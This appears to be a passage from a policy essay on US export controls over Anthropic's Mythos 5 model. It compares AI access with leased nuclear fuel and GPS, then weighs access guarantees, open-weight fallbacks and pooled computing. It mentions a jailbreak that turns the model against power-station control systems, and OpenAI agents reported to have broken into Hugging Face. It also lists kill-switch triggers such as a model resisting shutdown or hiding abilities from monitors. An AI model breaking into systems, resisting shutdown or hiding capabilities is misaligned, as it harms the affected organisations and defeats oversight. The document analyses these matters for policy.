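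Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. All the organisations were American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. A new filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupted harmless programming more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

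If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, custody would have let the government stop its use in one evening, which nobody could have done with an open-weight model. But the order also shut out foreign organisations that were using the models for defence. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### When using a model counts as exporting it

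American export law covers technology as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein considers what the government could have been trying to control in June: the weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the running model. The weights fit the law best, but API customers never receive them, so controlling the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff. A dangerous answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled hacking tool. Controlling all use is the hardest to justify, because most foreign customers don't ask for such information.

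Cloud companies had long assumed that export law did not apply to remote use. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions in which Commerce advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote use, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power. One rule that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country, as the Harvard Law Review points out. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, so the courts may never settle the question.

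In the terms of the 1946 plan, export law had covered the fuel, and the June order extended it to the electricity. Before then, a foreign customer could think that American security law did not concern it, because it never held anything sensitive. Since June, even a customer that receives only answers has had to consider that Commerce might require a licence.

### Government approval of customers

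The government also gained influence over models it had not formally restricted. In an executive order on 2 June, it asked companies to submit new models voluntarily for testing 30 days before release. On 26 June OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. Chatham House reports that it did so at the government's request, and Mayer Brown says the government knew who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and GPT-5.6 Sol later became its main general model. But companies now know what Commerce did to Anthropic, so such a request may be hard to refuse. An article in Tech Policy Press calls the result a de facto licensing regime and attributes it partly to suspicion that Chinese users could turn American models against American infrastructure.

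An agreement with the company gave a foreign government little assurance of access. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the order ended that within days.

G7 leaders met at Evian in France the following week. Newsday reports that President Emmanuel Macron said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and that he warned American companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light. He also led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives about supplying the most advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Chatham House warned that such a scheme would increase fears of a security gap between the countries inside it and the rest.

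Other Europeans wanted to depend less on the United States. *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (Davies, 2026) reported that the two countries thought Europe should build its own capacity while it still could. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known about their dependence but had never really felt it. But European cloud services could cost up to 40 per cent more, according to an executive at the consulting company Capgemini cited in ARY News' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*.

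The order may also lead to a permanent system of ranks among countries. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes a future in which different countries receive different versions of the same American models. Anthropic already sells one model under two sets of safeguards, so it would not have to train a new one. But it would need a reliable way to tell which country a customer belonged to, which it lacked in June.

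Several American commentators expect customers to leave. The think tank CEPA argues that the ban made Chinese open-weight models more attractive, because no country can suddenly stop people from using them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also says that countries that fear losing access may turn to China. Nuclear fuel offers some evidence of what customers in this position do, because the United States was once almost the only supplier outside the communist countries.

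### What happened with nuclear fuel

The United States began leasing enriched uranium to other countries in the 1950s, after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953. Under the standard early agreements, a country could lease up to six kilograms of uranium-235 for a research reactor, in fuel that was at most 20 per cent uranium-235 and so too dilute for a practical bomb. The United States kept ownership and could inspect the reactor. In 1956 Eisenhower set aside 20 tonnes of uranium-235 for sale or lease abroad. The leases combined denaturing with custody much as the consultants of 1946 had wanted, except that one country owned the material. The combination did not last. The United States later supplied some research reactors with uranium rich enough for a bomb, and by the end of the 1960s its power-reactor customers were buying their own uranium and paying the American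 government to enrich it.

In the 1970s these customers had two reasons to doubt their supplier. One was a shortage of capacity at the American enrichment plants. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran them, stopped accepting orders in July 1974 because it had sold all the capacity it expected to have. The other was a change of policy, which affected the Tarapur power station in India most. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply the station's enriched uranium for 30 years, and India had agreed to use no other. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a different reactor. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required countries without recognised nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear plants to international inspectors if they wanted American fuel. India refused. President Carter approved a last disputed shipment in 1980, and in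 1982 the governments agreed that France would supply the station instead.

The United States had good reasons to object to India's test, just as it would have good reasons to withdraw a model that someone was using as a weapon. But Tarapur had a 30-year promise from a government, far more than any of Anthropic's customers had, and Congress overrode it with a new law. The station kept running because another country could supply the fuel and there was time to arrange it. A power reactor needs fresh fuel only every year or two, and uranium keeps for decades, so a customer has much longer to find another supplier than the few hours Anthropic's customers had in June 2026.

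European countries had started building their own enrichment industry before the trouble with American supply in 1974. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, which led to the creation of Urenco. In 1973 France and several partners founded Eurodif, which opened a large plant in 1979. Doubts about American supply strengthened the case for both. By 2013, when the last of the old American enrichment plants closed, Urenco owned the only commercial enrichment plant operating in the United States. The Americans had lost their customers and much of their control over who got the fuel.

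The new plants also spread the dangerous technology. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor on Urenco's centrifuge project, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to make bomb material. Urenco would have existed without the shortage of 1974, so unreliable American supply did not cause this theft. But each country that builds its own plant to secure its supply creates another place to steal from, and so would each country that trains its own advanced AI models.

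The International Atomic Energy Agency later tried to reassure customers without encouraging more enrichment plants. Its board approved a fuel bank in 2010, and since 2019 the agency has kept a reserve in Kazakhstan of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a large power reactor for about three years. A country can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it can't get fuel elsewhere. It must also have all its nuclear material under international safeguards, with no unresolved questions about its compliance. The board set these conditions in advance to leave less room for politics when a country asks for fuel.

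A fuel bank is possible because the fuel is low-enriched, so suppliers risk little by letting an international agency distribute it. A neutral body that gave copies of Mythos 5 to countries that had lost access would give away the complete model. It could instead run the model itself and sell answers, which would protect the weights better. But the United States could then no longer withdraw access by giving Anthropic an order, so it would probably refuse to allow the arrangement.

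### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation is a closer match for API access, since users of the American GPS receive only a signal. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature that had degraded the civilian signal. This was more convincing than a promise not to use the feature, but Europe was already building Galileo.

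Ordinary phones now combine signals from several navigation systems, so having more than one system has not made navigation less reliable for anyone. Having several independent AI providers would make service more reliable, but an attacker refused by one provider could go to another. This is a much smaller problem with navigation signals.

### A guarantee for a hospital network

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access like those for energy and defence supplies. They want published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies, and remedies for customers who lose access. These terms limit the provider, or its government, to very different degrees. Published criteria make withdrawals easier to predict but leave the power to withdraw intact. Consultation delays a withdrawal by hours or days. Compensation may make a provider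 hesitate, but would do little to deter a government that does not pay it. An exception for allies is a real constraint, because the provider has to keep serving some users even when it cuts off the rest.

Suppose a group of hospitals in Portugal uses a restricted American model to watch its network at night and repair flaws in its software. Before giving up its night shift, the group asks for 30 days' notice of any withdrawal, whatever the reason. The provider and the American government both agree. One evening, researchers find that a simple trick lets anyone with an account make the model attack the control systems of power stations. The provider wants to shut the model down at once. If it keeps its promise, the hospitals' accounts stay open for 30 days, during which a criminal who steals one of their keys can use the trick. This is a realistic danger, since criminals whom Anthropic suspected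 of belonging to ShinyHunters used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks. If the provider breaks its promise, nobody watches the hospitals' network that night, because the night staff have gone.

The June order lasted 18 days, so a 30-day notice period would have kept it from affecting these hospitals. That would have been a good result if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but if Sacks was right, the hospitals' accounts would have remained a way to get at a cyber weapon for the whole period.

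One compromise is an exception for emergencies, but somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency. The Commerce Department acted in June on grounds of national security, so an exception that left the decision to the government would have covered the case the hospitals feared. An independent panel could decide instead, and the provider would have to keep the service running until it did. Both sides might accept a panel that could meet within a day, but it could stop the American government from withdrawing an American product, and governments dislike such limits.

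American politicians have been moving in the other direction. In July two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, gives Lieu's view that the government needs clear authority to shut down such systems. Under the bill, according to The Next Web, the government could step in if a model resisted being shut down, hid an ability from its monitors, killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill would help foreign customers in one respect, because its triggers are clearer than anything Commerce published in June. But no provider would pay such fines to keep a promise to a customer, even a hospital, so customers would still lose access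 if the government ordered a shutdown.

A provider might find it easier to keep a more modest promise to the hospitals, that if it withdrew the best model, a weaker one would take over the same night. The June order did not restrict Anthropic's other models, and Fable 5 already passes requests it may not answer to an older model. The provider could still remove a newly discovered danger, and the hospitals would have a worse night watch instead of none. The American government would also have to promise not to restrict the older model, but that promise would be easier to make about a model whose abilities were already common.

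### Local computers, open models and pooled capacity

The other remedies that Woodward and Rogoyski propose depend less on promises. One is local inference, or running models on computers inside the country that uses them. They estimate that a modest national facility for government and essential services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If the facility runs a licensed American model, the provider has to hand over the weights. Unless the provider had built in a lock, the model would keep working after an American order to cut off access, but the provider would also have less control over it. A lock would make the country dependent on the provider again.

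A national data centre does not by itself end a country's dependence on others. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 per cent have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Their British example, a supercomputer in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can therefore run and test models at home, but it still has to get the best ones from the United States.

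An open-weight fallback doesn't require the American provider to give up control of its own model, because the fallback comes from another developer, which gave up control by publishing it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open model in reserve. They also advise organisations doing security work to practise switching to it. The hospitals in the example would get a somewhat less capable model, but no foreign official could turn it off.

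Other countries would need to store the weights on their own disks before they needed to use them. In July the American government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. CEPA's claim that no country can ban an open model is therefore too strong. A government can forbid its citizens to use a model and close the websites that distribute it, though it can't reach copies that people abroad have already stored. In a presidential memorandum of June 2026, the American government gave its own security agencies similar advice, telling them to use models from several suppliers and keep control of the systems that run them.

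Some countries may prefer to share the cost. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, Fortune reports. If the pool only ran open models, American providers would lose some business but keep control of their models. If it trained a model as capable as Mythos 5, it would become another custodian, and anyone Anthropic refused could apply there instead. American custody would then protect the public only as well as the pool's checks did.

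The members would also depend on whichever country had the computers. In 1975 Iran bought an indirect share of about 10 per cent in Eurodif and lent a billion dollars towards its enrichment plant in France. After the 1979 revolution Iran and France disputed the investment, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from it. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason why Iran needs its own enrichment plants. The members of an AI pool would have to agree in advance whether a member that quarrelled with the host could keep using the computers, and the host would probably want the right to refuse.
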